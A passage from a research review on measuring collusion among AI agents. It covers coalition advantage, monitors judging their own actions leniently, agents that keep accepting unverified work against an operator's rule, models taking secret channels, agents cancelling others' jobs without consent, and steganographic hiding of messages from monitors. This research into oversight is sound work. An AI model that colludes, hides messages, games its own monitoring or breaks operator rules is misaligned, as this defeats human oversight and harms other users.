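In the unprompted condition, 11 of the 19 models (58 percent) had a positive coalition advantage. In the prompted condition, 15 did (79 percent). A private channel with no effect would still produce a positive value in about half of the models, and 11 or more positive results would occur by chance about one time in three. The unprompted result is therefore weak evidence that most of the models colluded. Fifteen or more positive results would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, so the instruction to collude probably helped the coalitions.

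The significance tests in the paper's appendix support this reading of the unprompted result. They compare each model's results on the same ten randomly generated projects with and without the private channel. The channel raised coalition advantage by 0.31 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small loss. But the channel clearly changed what the agents wrote. Another model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and its ratings rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

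The models whose conversations looked most collusive did not gain the most. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in coalition advantage and the change in the rating was −0.24 without the instruction to collude and −0.14 with it. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, and 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then choose actions that have little effect on the task.

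One model, GPT-4.1-mini, may have gone further. After it showed a large gain in the first ten projects, Nakamura and colleagues extended its test to 50. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they picked the model for its high initial result. Among 19 models, some will do well on the first ten projects by luck, and those ten presumably still count towards the average of the 50. Testing the model on new projects would be more convincing.

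The experiment therefore shows that a private channel leads models to talk in ways that look collusive, but not that models in general use the channel to gain an advantage without being told to.

### Secrecy, membership and intent

A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and extra capacity to communicate. Two honest agents could use it to avoid clashing over a task and end up with less regret than the rest of the team, which would raise coalition advantage just as collusion would. The control has neither the secrecy nor the extra capacity, so it can't separate their effects. An extra channel that all agents could read would be a closer comparison.

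Nakamura and colleagues tested a countermeasure to collusion. They told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude, and in half of the runs a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning to the whole team. Monitored pairs could send as many private messages as unmonitored pairs, but their coalition advantage was 0.42 rather than 3.80, which suggests that these coalitions needed secrecy. Because these pairs were told to collude, the result is weak evidence about pairs that have a private channel but no such instruction.

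Coalition advantage also requires the evaluator to know who might be in the coalition. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers had chosen the two agents. Without that knowledge, an evaluator might test every possible pair and pick the highest value, which would be a mistake. In the collision between Ana and Ben, the three possible pairs have these values:

| Suspected pair | Regret inside | Regret outside | Coalition advantage |
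|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | (6 + 8)/2 = 7 | 1 | −6 |
| Ben and Cara | (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ana and Cara | (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 | 8 | 4.5 |

Ana and Cara look like successful colluders, although they did nothing together. An evaluator who picks the two agents with the least regret will always find a positive value, unless all agents have the same regret. A team of six has 15 pairs to search, and a swarm has far more groups. The evaluator would have to compare the highest value with the highest values that the same search finds in teams known to be honest.

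Even a correct guess about membership leaves the agents' intentions open. Nakamura and colleagues describe a colluding agent as one that pursues a mixture of two goals:

(1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × the coalition's hidden objective

λ is 0 for an honest agent and 1 for an agent that cares only about the coalition. But λ is a way of thinking about the agents, and it cannot be observed directly in a language model. The scores depend only on the final choices. In the steered run, if Ana had overlooked the review and Ben and Cara had picked their tasks independently, Ana would still have ended up with the documentation, and overall regret and coalition advantage would both still be 6. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as the agents' messages.

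### Gains that leave the total unchanged

The quiet swap in the example is harder to detect than the steered run. Ben takes the code from Ana and Cara takes the tests, which leaves Ana with the review. Ben and Cara each earn 1 more than under the best plan, and Ana earns 2 less. The total is still 24, which matches the optimum and is better than the ordinary run. Coalition advantage is also 0. Ana's regret is 0 because it is measured with Ben and Cara's choices fixed, and the review is the best task left.

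Even a slightly disloyal coalition would prefer this outcome. If Ben and Cara's hidden objective is their own combined reward, the swap raises it from 14 to 16 without hurting the team, so any λ above 0 is enough.

Nakamura and colleagues produced a similar result in a simulated hospital, where some agents schedule patients for their departments and another, the provisioner, distributes supplies. The researchers told coalitions of agents to favour their own members while keeping the overall result roughly unchanged. Coalitions that included the provisioner did this with all three models tested. Overall regret matched that of the honest runs, but coalition advantage was positive, so the second measure showed the gain, unlike in the quiet swap. Coalitions of departments alone were less successful because they did not control the supplies everyone needed.

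Behaviour that harms other agents can even improve the total. In the shared-budget task, Paliskara and colleagues found that GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or scaled down other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the budget went to more valuable jobs. The users whose jobs were cancelled might well object, but under a baseline based only on the total, the interference would count as an improvement.

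Designers can add such harms to the objective. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of agents that schedule a meeting correctly but leak private calendar information. The designer subtracts a penalty for each leak, so a schedule worth 24 with a penalty of 5 scores 19. A penalty for Ana's drop from 10 to 8 would also expose the quiet swap. But the evaluator must be able to detect the harm, and the penalty must be large enough to meet the threshold, so a threshold of 5 would catch a leak only if the penalty were at least 5.

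The designer's goal may also be the wrong standard. Nakamura and colleagues point out that if a system's task is unethical or unsafe, people might want its agents to sabotage the task together. Agents that jointly refused to help with a fraud would fall far short of what the system was built to achieve, so they would count as colluding under the definition.

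## Experimental baselines: change one thing and keep the rest

A researcher who can rerun a system doesn't have to calculate what would have happened without coordination. The researcher can run the same agents on the same task again, with one possible route to coordination closed, and compare the results:

effect of the route = outcome with the route open − outcome with the route closed

An experimental baseline is a run of the same system with one thing changed, so it doesn't require inventing payoffs or working out the best possible plan. Suppose a monitor misses 30 of 100 harmful actions, but only 25 when it can no longer tell which model produced them. Hard cases and shared blind spots affect both runs and cancel out, so only 5 misses depend on the monitor being able to identify the model. Colosseum uses this kind of baseline in its control condition, where no pair of agents has a private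 channel.

The comparison is less reliable when the intervention changes more than one thing. For example, wiping an agent's memory removes any understanding it had with a partner, but also everything it had learned about the task. Even when an intervention changes exactly one thing, it may have a real effect that isn't evidence of collusion.

### Hiding who took the action

Khullar and colleagues measured how leniently monitors judge their own work by changing only where an action appeared. Either a user presented the action in a new conversation, or it appeared as the monitor's own work, in the monitor's previous turn or earlier in the same reply. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated how risky or how correct the actions were.

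The clearest results come from software patches, because running the official tests shows which patches work. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect rater scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for patches written by GPT-5.

| Monitor | New conversation | Previous turn | Same reply |
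|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rating its own patches | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rating GPT-5's patches | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In a new conversation, GPT-5 ranked about 1 pair of patches in 100 wrongly. When it wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, it ranked about 11 in 100 wrongly, mainly because it gave broken patches higher ratings. Other tasks produced larger differences. In one, monitors were five times as likely to approve insecure code that a model had written after reading malicious instructions hidden in the files. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

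The first row of the table is an on-policy evaluation, which tests a monitor on actions it has just produced. The second is an off-policy evaluation, which uses fixed actions from elsewhere. Off-policy tests let a developer reuse the same examples for every monitor, but they usually miss this bias. Placing another model's patch in the monitor's own turn had little effect, and across pairs of models, ratings rose most when a model rated its own patch. The monitor apparently has to recognize the work in some way. The bias did appear off-policy in some other tasks, including one about scam emails and malware warnings. The two rows also use different monitors, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at rating code. But GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a new conversation, so it could tell good patches from bad ones.

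Khullar and colleagues doubt that this leniency comes from scheming, in which a model deliberately and secretly pursues its own goals. They compare the bias to the way people tend to defend choices they have already made. One of their controls supports this view. Telling a model who had written an insecure patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10, whereas a monitor that deliberately protected copies of itself would have reason to react to that information, unless it suspected a test. The experiment therefore isolates an effect of authorship that probably doesn't involve collusion.

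### When rewording changes more than the style

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) altered answers to hide which model had written them. Five models answered questions about long passages, then each judged its own answers against another model's. The analysis kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer. When the judge's own answer was wrong, picking it harmed whoever relied on the verdict. Judges were more likely to pick their own wrong answer if they had identified it as theirs in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.63.

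Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms, which made the judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. The table shows the results for four more judges.

| Judge | Recognized its own answers (before → after) | Picked the rival's correct answer over its own wrong one (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
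| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

A synonym could also make an answer worse, which would give the judge a legitimate reason to reject it. To check this, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge to compare the same altered answers in pairs where two other models had written the answers. Judges' preferences changed much less than when their own answers were altered. Thirty people who compared 500 answers with their altered versions found no difference in quality. Loss of quality is therefore not the main explanation, but there is some doubt about recognition too, because the table shows that Mistral-Small rarely recognized its own answers even before the change, yet its accuracy improved the most.

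To remove the remaining clues, the next intervention had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. But recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief. Once the style no longer differed, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own.

A judge that misread the passage will make the same mistake when it answers and when it judges, so its preference for its own answer comes from that mistake. Rewording the answer to hide its author cannot remove this preference, which is a problem for anyone who uses rewording to build a baseline. Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating the preference completely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

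A judge might also have accepted the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) shows that correcting the baseline removes most of the measured self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 46.6 to 8.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 16.2 to −7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A statistically significant bias remained for the three Qwen models but not for the two Llama models.

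### Taking away the reward, the partner or the memory

Authorship matters within a single judgement, but agents that work together repeatedly can also develop habits. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what keeps such habits going, using a setting devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check whether a piece of Python code meets its specification. They exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, too long to fit in the messages, so an agent must always reject to follow the rule. But agents earn points for verdicts that match the true quality of the work, and since the work is usually sound, accepting usually earns points. An episode counts as collusive if both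 agents accept.

Agents with no history reject at first. Cahyono let each pair play for rewards until both agents had accepted in two episodes, and then saved their history. He collected 15 histories from each of three models. He resumed each history several times, making a different change each time, so every pair served as its own comparison. He replaced an agent by wiping its memory. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next five episodes.

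| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

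In the DeepSeek column, stopping the reward has no effect and replacing both agents lowers the rate by only 21 points, but making both changes lowers it by 100 points. Either the reward or the memory of earlier episodes is enough to produce most of the behaviour, so a researcher who removed only one would greatly underestimate its importance.

A baseline that never includes the incentive and one that removes it later also lead to opposite conclusions about its effect. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded in ten episodes, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour. Once the behaviour had formed, removing the reward had little effect.

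The effect of punishment varied by model and by whether the penalty was explained. A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance, with no explanation, left the rates at 66, 100 and 98 percent for the three models. When a message also named the violation, the rates were 19, 82 and 86 percent.

### Was it the pair or the agent?

Replacing a partner should end behaviour that depends on an understanding between two particular agents. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms trained by trial and error stop colluding when they face a new rival, because each has adapted to its old one.

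The language models behaved differently. When the reward stopped and a newcomer replaced one agent, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the measure for the pair fell to zero. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini. An evaluator who looked only at the pair would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. When the reward continued, collusion often returned, and for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini it returned faster than two newcomers developed it. In GPT-6-Luna pairs, it returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, while two new agents developed it that quickly in 2 of 15. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

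Cahyono concludes that the agents had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, whoever their partner was. The partner still had some influence, since Gemini agents had accepted every time when paired with their old partners. But an agent that keeps accepting a new partner's work while that partner rejects the agent's work is hardly taking part in a mutual arrangement.

Other evidence also suggests something milder than a conspiracy. Only 9 of the 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement, as when one agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the rest, at least one agent had relaxed the rule without discussing it. Cahyono also planted faults in Bob's work, with the message limit lifted so that complete logs could get through. Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether they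 had received the complete log. None lied to protect its partner, although the same agents had broken the operator's rule by accepting 50 of 60 pieces of work without a complete log.

These results may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because they come from one artificial game and from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In a pilot with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that rewards had stopped reduced collusion to 4 percent of episodes (1 in 25), compared with 56 percent in the coding task.

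### What a memory wipe removes

After the reward stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion completely, but a full wipe removes many kinds of record at once. Cahyono therefore also deleted one kind at a time.

| Record deleted when the reward stopped | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |

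GPT-6-Luna's behaviour depended on the past messages, while DeepSeek's stayed the same when any single record was removed. The same intervention can therefore be a sound baseline for one model and useless for another. An evaluator who deleted only the chat between two DeepSeek agents would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that their shared history did not matter.

A baseline of newcomers also assumes that newcomers behave well. They do in this game, because they reject until they learn otherwise from rewards. The same design failed when Cahyono tried it in a pricing market with two GPT-6-Luna firms. Newcomers opened near the highest price they had been shown, which was above the monopoly price. Replacing a colluding firm with a newcomer ended the collusion by raising prices even further. Measured against those newcomers, collusion would have appeared to lower prices.

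### Offering a fair tool instead of a secret one

An agent that accepts a means of colluding may want to collude, or it may accept any tool that looks useful. Zeng and Rudzicz tried to separate these explanations by offering harmless alternatives. Before their bluffing game, they offered models either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic advice, and described both as unfair to the others. The fair alternatives were an analysis tool and a guidance tool that every player could use. Ten of the twelve models accepted the secret offers at least 98 percent of the time.

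The same ten models accepted the fair tools at least 95 percent of the time, so their acceptance of the secret tools shows that a warning about unfairness didn't deter them, not that they particularly favor collusion. The two models that refused the secret tools, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from each other. The table compares them with GPT-4.1, using the secret channel and the analysis tool. The neutral wording keeps the channel private but doesn't call it unfair.

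| Model | Wording of the offers | Accepts secret channel | Accepts fair tool | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Explicit | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Neutral | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Explicit | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Neutral | 58% | 0% | +58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explicit | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Neutral | 100% | 0% | +100 |

With explicit wording, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer and Claude refused every offer, so the difference in acceptance rates is zero for both. An evaluator needs to report both rates, because the difference alone doesn't show how often a model will take up a chance to collude. With neutral wording, Qwen prefers the secret tool, so an evaluator who used only explicit offers would wrongly trust it to distinguish fair from unfair tools. Neutral wording is the more realistic test, since someone who wanted agents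 to collude would have no reason to warn them that the tool was unfair.

The alternatives are not exact equivalents, however. The secret channel lets an agent exchange messages with a partner, whereas the analysis tool only summarizes play. An advantage that nobody else has is also worth more in a competitive game than one available to everyone. A model could prefer the channel for either reason. Offering the same channel with its messages visible to all players would better isolate the effect of secrecy.

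Small changes in the prompt can also erase an effect. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted every neutral offer of the secret channel when the prompt didn't mention an observer. When the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, the model refused every time, even if the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision. Mentioning an evaluator in both versions of an experiment keeps the comparison fair, but may remove the behaviour the experiment was supposed to measure.

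### What the secret tools did to the game

Accepting a tool is different from using it to harm others, so Zeng and Rudzicz also let four smaller models play games with the tools. They introduced the offers at game 20 of 50. Since play might change over 50 games anyway, they ran the same sequence without an offer and compared the corresponding games.

In the bluffing game, the secret channel reduced the rate at which partners challenged other players' claims from 97.6 to 30.7 percent, and the partners' scores rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. The other players averaged 3.1 points, compared with 3.9 in the matching games without a channel. About three quarters of the secret messages contained promises not to challenge the partner. These results satisfy the weak definition of collusion, because the partners scored more and the other players scored less.

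The results of a second game were less clear. Its players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and can briefly freeze one another. After two players gained a secret channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 apples per game. The partners' own average also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9, though that change was not statistically significant. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the partners still gained, because their cumulative scores rose above those in the run without a tool. The harm to the other players is obvious, but the weak definition depends on the partners' gain, which is less certain.

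The secret advice is also a less convincing test of voluntary coordination than the channel. In the bluffing game, the advice was to challenge the other players and not one's partner, so any effect could come from agents following the advice rather than making their own plan.

### Why innocent messages are a circular baseline

When agents already communicate, closing the channel would also stop legitimate cooperation. An evaluator might want to know whether the agents are hiding information in messages that look innocent, which is called steganography. The traditional way to detect it is to compare a suspicious message with a reference set of innocent ones.

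Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that using a reference set of innocent messages is circular for language models. The set is meant to help the evaluator tell which messages hide nothing, but the evaluator must already know this to collect it. Borrowing messages from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies between models and with their training. Comparing messages with a reference set can also flag strange wording that may be a harmless result of training, and miss a well-designed scheme whose messages are statistically identical to innocent ones.

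Anwar and colleagues look at what a message enables its reader to do. Hidden information that serves some purpose must eventually change the receiver's decisions. The evaluator can therefore give the same message to the suspected receiver and to a trusted outsider, a comparable model that doesn't know how to decode any hidden content. If the message helps the receiver more than the outsider, it may contain information that the outsider cannot read.

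### The steganographic gap

The evaluator first chooses a task with known answers and a score, such as accuracy. Each reader attempts the task with and without the message. The value of the message to a reader is

I = score with the message − score without it

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the receiver's gain and the outsider's:

gap = I(receiver) − I(outsider)

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalized version, provided that the gain is positive:

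normalized gap = 1 − I(outsider) / I(receiver)

A normalized gap of 0 means both readers gained equally, and 1 means only the receiver gained. The next table gives an invented example in which all readers see the same message.

| Reader | Accuracy without message | Accuracy with message | Gain | Gap | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 | | |
| Comparable outsider | 50% | 70% | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
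| Weaker outsider | 20% | 65% | 45 | −5 | −0.125 |

The comparable outsider gained only half as much from the message as the receiver, which suggests hidden content. The weaker outsider couldn't read that content either, and its final accuracy was the lowest of the three. But its starting accuracy was so low that the openly readable part of the message helped it more than the whole message helped the receiver. The gap was therefore negative, and the measurement didn't detect the hidden content.

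Anwar and colleagues saw this effect when they scrambled part of a reasoning trace for the outsider while the receiver read the original. With the same 14-billion-parameter model in both roles, the normalized gap rose steadily from 0 to 1 as they scrambled more of the text. With a 3-billion-parameter outsider, the gap was negative when they scrambled only a little of it.

A much stronger outsider can cause the opposite error. If it answers 85 percent of the questions correctly without the message, it can gain at most 15 points. The gap from a receiver that gains 40 would be at least 25, even if the message hid nothing. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders of different abilities and treating a gap that persists with capable ones as stronger evidence. The comparison should also include each outsider's score without the message, so that readers don't mistake a small gain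 from a high starting score for a failure to understand the message.

### Hidden, open and irrelevant content

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to reason about coin flips in private code words. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the outsider had no training in the code, 0.29 when it knew part of the code, and about 0 when the receiver and outsider were identical. The measure therefore responds to knowledge of a code, at least when researchers have supplied the code themselves. Current models have only limited ability to hide information, so these tests do not show how well the measure would detect a scheme that agents developed on their own.

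The result also depends on the task. When the scrambling changed words but not numbers, the gap was close to zero for solving mathematics problems, because the outsider could still read the numbers it needed. The gap was large when the task was to tell whether the same traces mentioned being evaluated. An evaluator who tests only whether a message helps with the official task could miss a message about avoiding the monitor. Using several tasks reduces this risk, but the evaluator still has to think of the right ones.

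A message can also be harmful without hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on them from the summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively without naming their nationality. The trained model and an untrained outsider both predicted about 88 percent of the decisions from the summaries, but the outsider gained more from reading them, which gave a normalized gap of −1. That is correct for a measure of secrecy, because any capable reader could pick up the tone. But the summaries still carried the discrimination into the decisions, and an evaluator who treated a negative gap as a sign of safety would have missed it.

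Paraphrasing is a simpler way to look for hidden content. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic has used it on models' reasoning, training one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then checking whether the first performs better. As in the study of judges, rewording may change more than the researcher intended. A paraphrase can preserve a hidden code or lose a legitimate step in the argument, and the base model may fail to learn a code that was useful to the original model. Comparing two readers of the same message avoids these problems because the message doesn't change.

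The outsider comparison also has weaknesses. A poorly prompted outsider may miss usable information, which makes the gap too large. A receiver that suspects a test may deliberately perform badly, which makes the gap too small, and one that waits until after the test to act on a message may show no gap. The gap also can't be used to tell whether anyone meant to hide anything. In a test with a trained code, the gap was smaller for outsiders from the receiver's own model family than for outsiders from a newer family, perhaps because related models interpret text in similar ways. Two related models may therefore understand each other's shorthand better than any outsider could, even if neither is keeping a secret.

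## Independence baselines: what would agents do without influencing each other?

An independence baseline predicts how often agents would act alike if none influenced another. The evaluator measures each agent's behavior separately, combines the results as if the agents were independent, and treats any similarity beyond that prediction as dependence. This requires only a record of what each agent did, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the payoffs, identify a best plan or run the system a second time.

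Suppose two monitors review the same harmful actions, and each misses 10 percent of them. If a miss by one monitor makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of joint errors into this product and a second term for dependence:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

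Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the monitors' errors. When both miss rates are 10 percent, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ. If 5 percent of the actions get past both monitors, ρ is about 0.44.

### Hard cases look like coordination

The prediction of 1 percent assumes that all harmful actions are equally hard to recognize. Suppose all the misses fall in the harder half of the cases, where each monitor misses 20 percent. Both monitors then miss 4 percent of that half (0.2 × 0.2), or 2 percent of all cases. That is double the prediction, although neither monitor has influenced the other. The effect grows as the difficulty is concentrated in fewer cases.

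| Share of cases where all misses fall | Each monitor's miss rate there | Both miss, out of all cases | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1 |

A joint miss rate of 5 percent could therefore come from coordination or from a difficult fifth of the cases. An evaluator can try to separate the two by sorting cases by difficulty and testing for dependence within each group. But the measure of difficulty has to come from something other than the two monitors' own results. If the evaluator labels a case as hard because both monitors missed it, the dependence disappears by definition. Miss rates from other AI monitors are a better guide, but if those monitors share a blind spot with the suspected pair, the evaluator will count the blind spot as difficulty too.

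### Agreement adjusted for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 81 percent of cases and both are wrong in 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

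error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example where all misses fall in the harder half, the monitors agree on 84 percent of cases, and their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Two monitors that are each right only half the time and agree on 60 percent of cases score higher, at 0.2, because chance alone would produce only 50 percent agreement.

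*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Chance agreement is the probability that both models would pick the right answer, or the same wrong one, if they answered independently. For two models that are right 70 percent of the time on questions with four options, this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. If they agree 76 percent of the time, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

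Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar nine AI judges were to 39 models whose answers they graded. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the analysis accounted for the models' accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain this trend. Difficulty could still explain part of the similarity at any given level of capability, because CAPA assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question.

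Newer studies find strong dependence in panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one such question. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

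Adding more LLM judges to a panel adds few effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three language tasks. These judges had no reason or opportunity to collude, but an evaluator who used independent errors as the baseline would find overwhelming evidence of coordination.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists several possible explanations for the shared errors of AI graders, including shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct grades. Its data were not enough to tell these explanations apart.

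### A guessing game without messages

When agents act repeatedly, an evaluator can build the baseline by scrambling the records of their actions. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did this with a guessing game. In each round, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not see one another's guesses, and do not know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

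Agents that all think alike usually fail. If the target is 253 and ten agents each guess 25, the total is 250 and the feedback is "too low"; if they each then guess 26, the total is 260 and the feedback is "too high". Ten identical whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach 253 some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents with personas also had to consider what others might guess and adjust their guesses to complement those of the others.

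Suppose two agents alternate between guessing 20 and 30, with one guessing 20 whenever the other guesses 30. The table shows their guesses over four rounds and what remains of this pattern after three kinds of scrambling.

| Record | Agent A | Agent B | Total in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 30, 20, 30, 20 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Guesses swapped between agents in rounds 1 and 4 | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
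| B's guesses shifted by one round | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 40, 60, 40, 60 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 moved before rounds 1 and 2 | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 30, 20, 30, 20 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |

Swapping guesses within a round preserves the round's total but removes any lasting role, such as one agent always guessing low. Shifting one agent's guesses in time preserves that agent's own pattern but removes how it lines up with the other agent's guesses. Moving whole rounds together preserves how the guesses line up within each round and removes only longer sequences, and in this example it changes nothing.

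Riedl used the swap to test for roles and a time shuffle to test for mutual adjustment. The main text describes the time shuffle as shifting guesses to disrupt the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. Agents that compensate for each other within a round would differ from the first kind of shuffled data but not necessarily from the second.

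### What counted as coordination

Riedl's measures use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One of them asks whether the group's error (its total minus the target) predicts the next round's error better than the individual guesses do:

score = I(group error now; next group error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; next group error)

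where I is mutual information. A positive score means that the whole carries predictive information beyond the sum of its parts. Riedl compared each group's score with the scores of shuffled versions of the same record.

The results were mixed. Only about 3.5 percent of groups scored significantly above the shuffled data at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance. Combining all the groups gave a highly significant effect, but a few extreme groups can produce such a result. The typical score, after subtracting the median shuffled score, was above zero in all three conditions.

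Another measure, how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error, showed a clearer difference. The guesses predicted the error no better than shuffled data did in the plain and persona conditions, but clearly better when agents were told to think about the others. But this instruction did not significantly change how often groups found the target.

The choice of comparison could reverse the conclusion. The agents all receive the same feedback, so they may raise and lower their guesses together without adjusting to one another. As a stricter baseline, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint of the remaining range and measured how far the real agents departed from them. The table shows p-values from a version of the analysis that sorts guesses into three levels and tests whether two agents' guesses jointly predict their next ones. Values below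 0.05 count as evidence of coordination.

| Condition | After removing steady time trends | After removing simulated midpoint guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The condition designed to produce coordination is the only one that shows none against the simpler baseline and the only one that shows any against the midpoint guessers. Riedl prefers the midpoint guessers, the stricter baseline, because they remove behaviour that independent agents would show in response to the same feedback. That is a good reason, but the evidence is modest because the records are short, dividing them into three levels leaves little data in each, and a p-value of 0.025 is not strong when the analysis includes so many tests.

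### Shared information and joint information

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should not call a group more than the sum of its parts without saying what kind of information its members carry. They divide the information that two agents have about an outcome into four parts:

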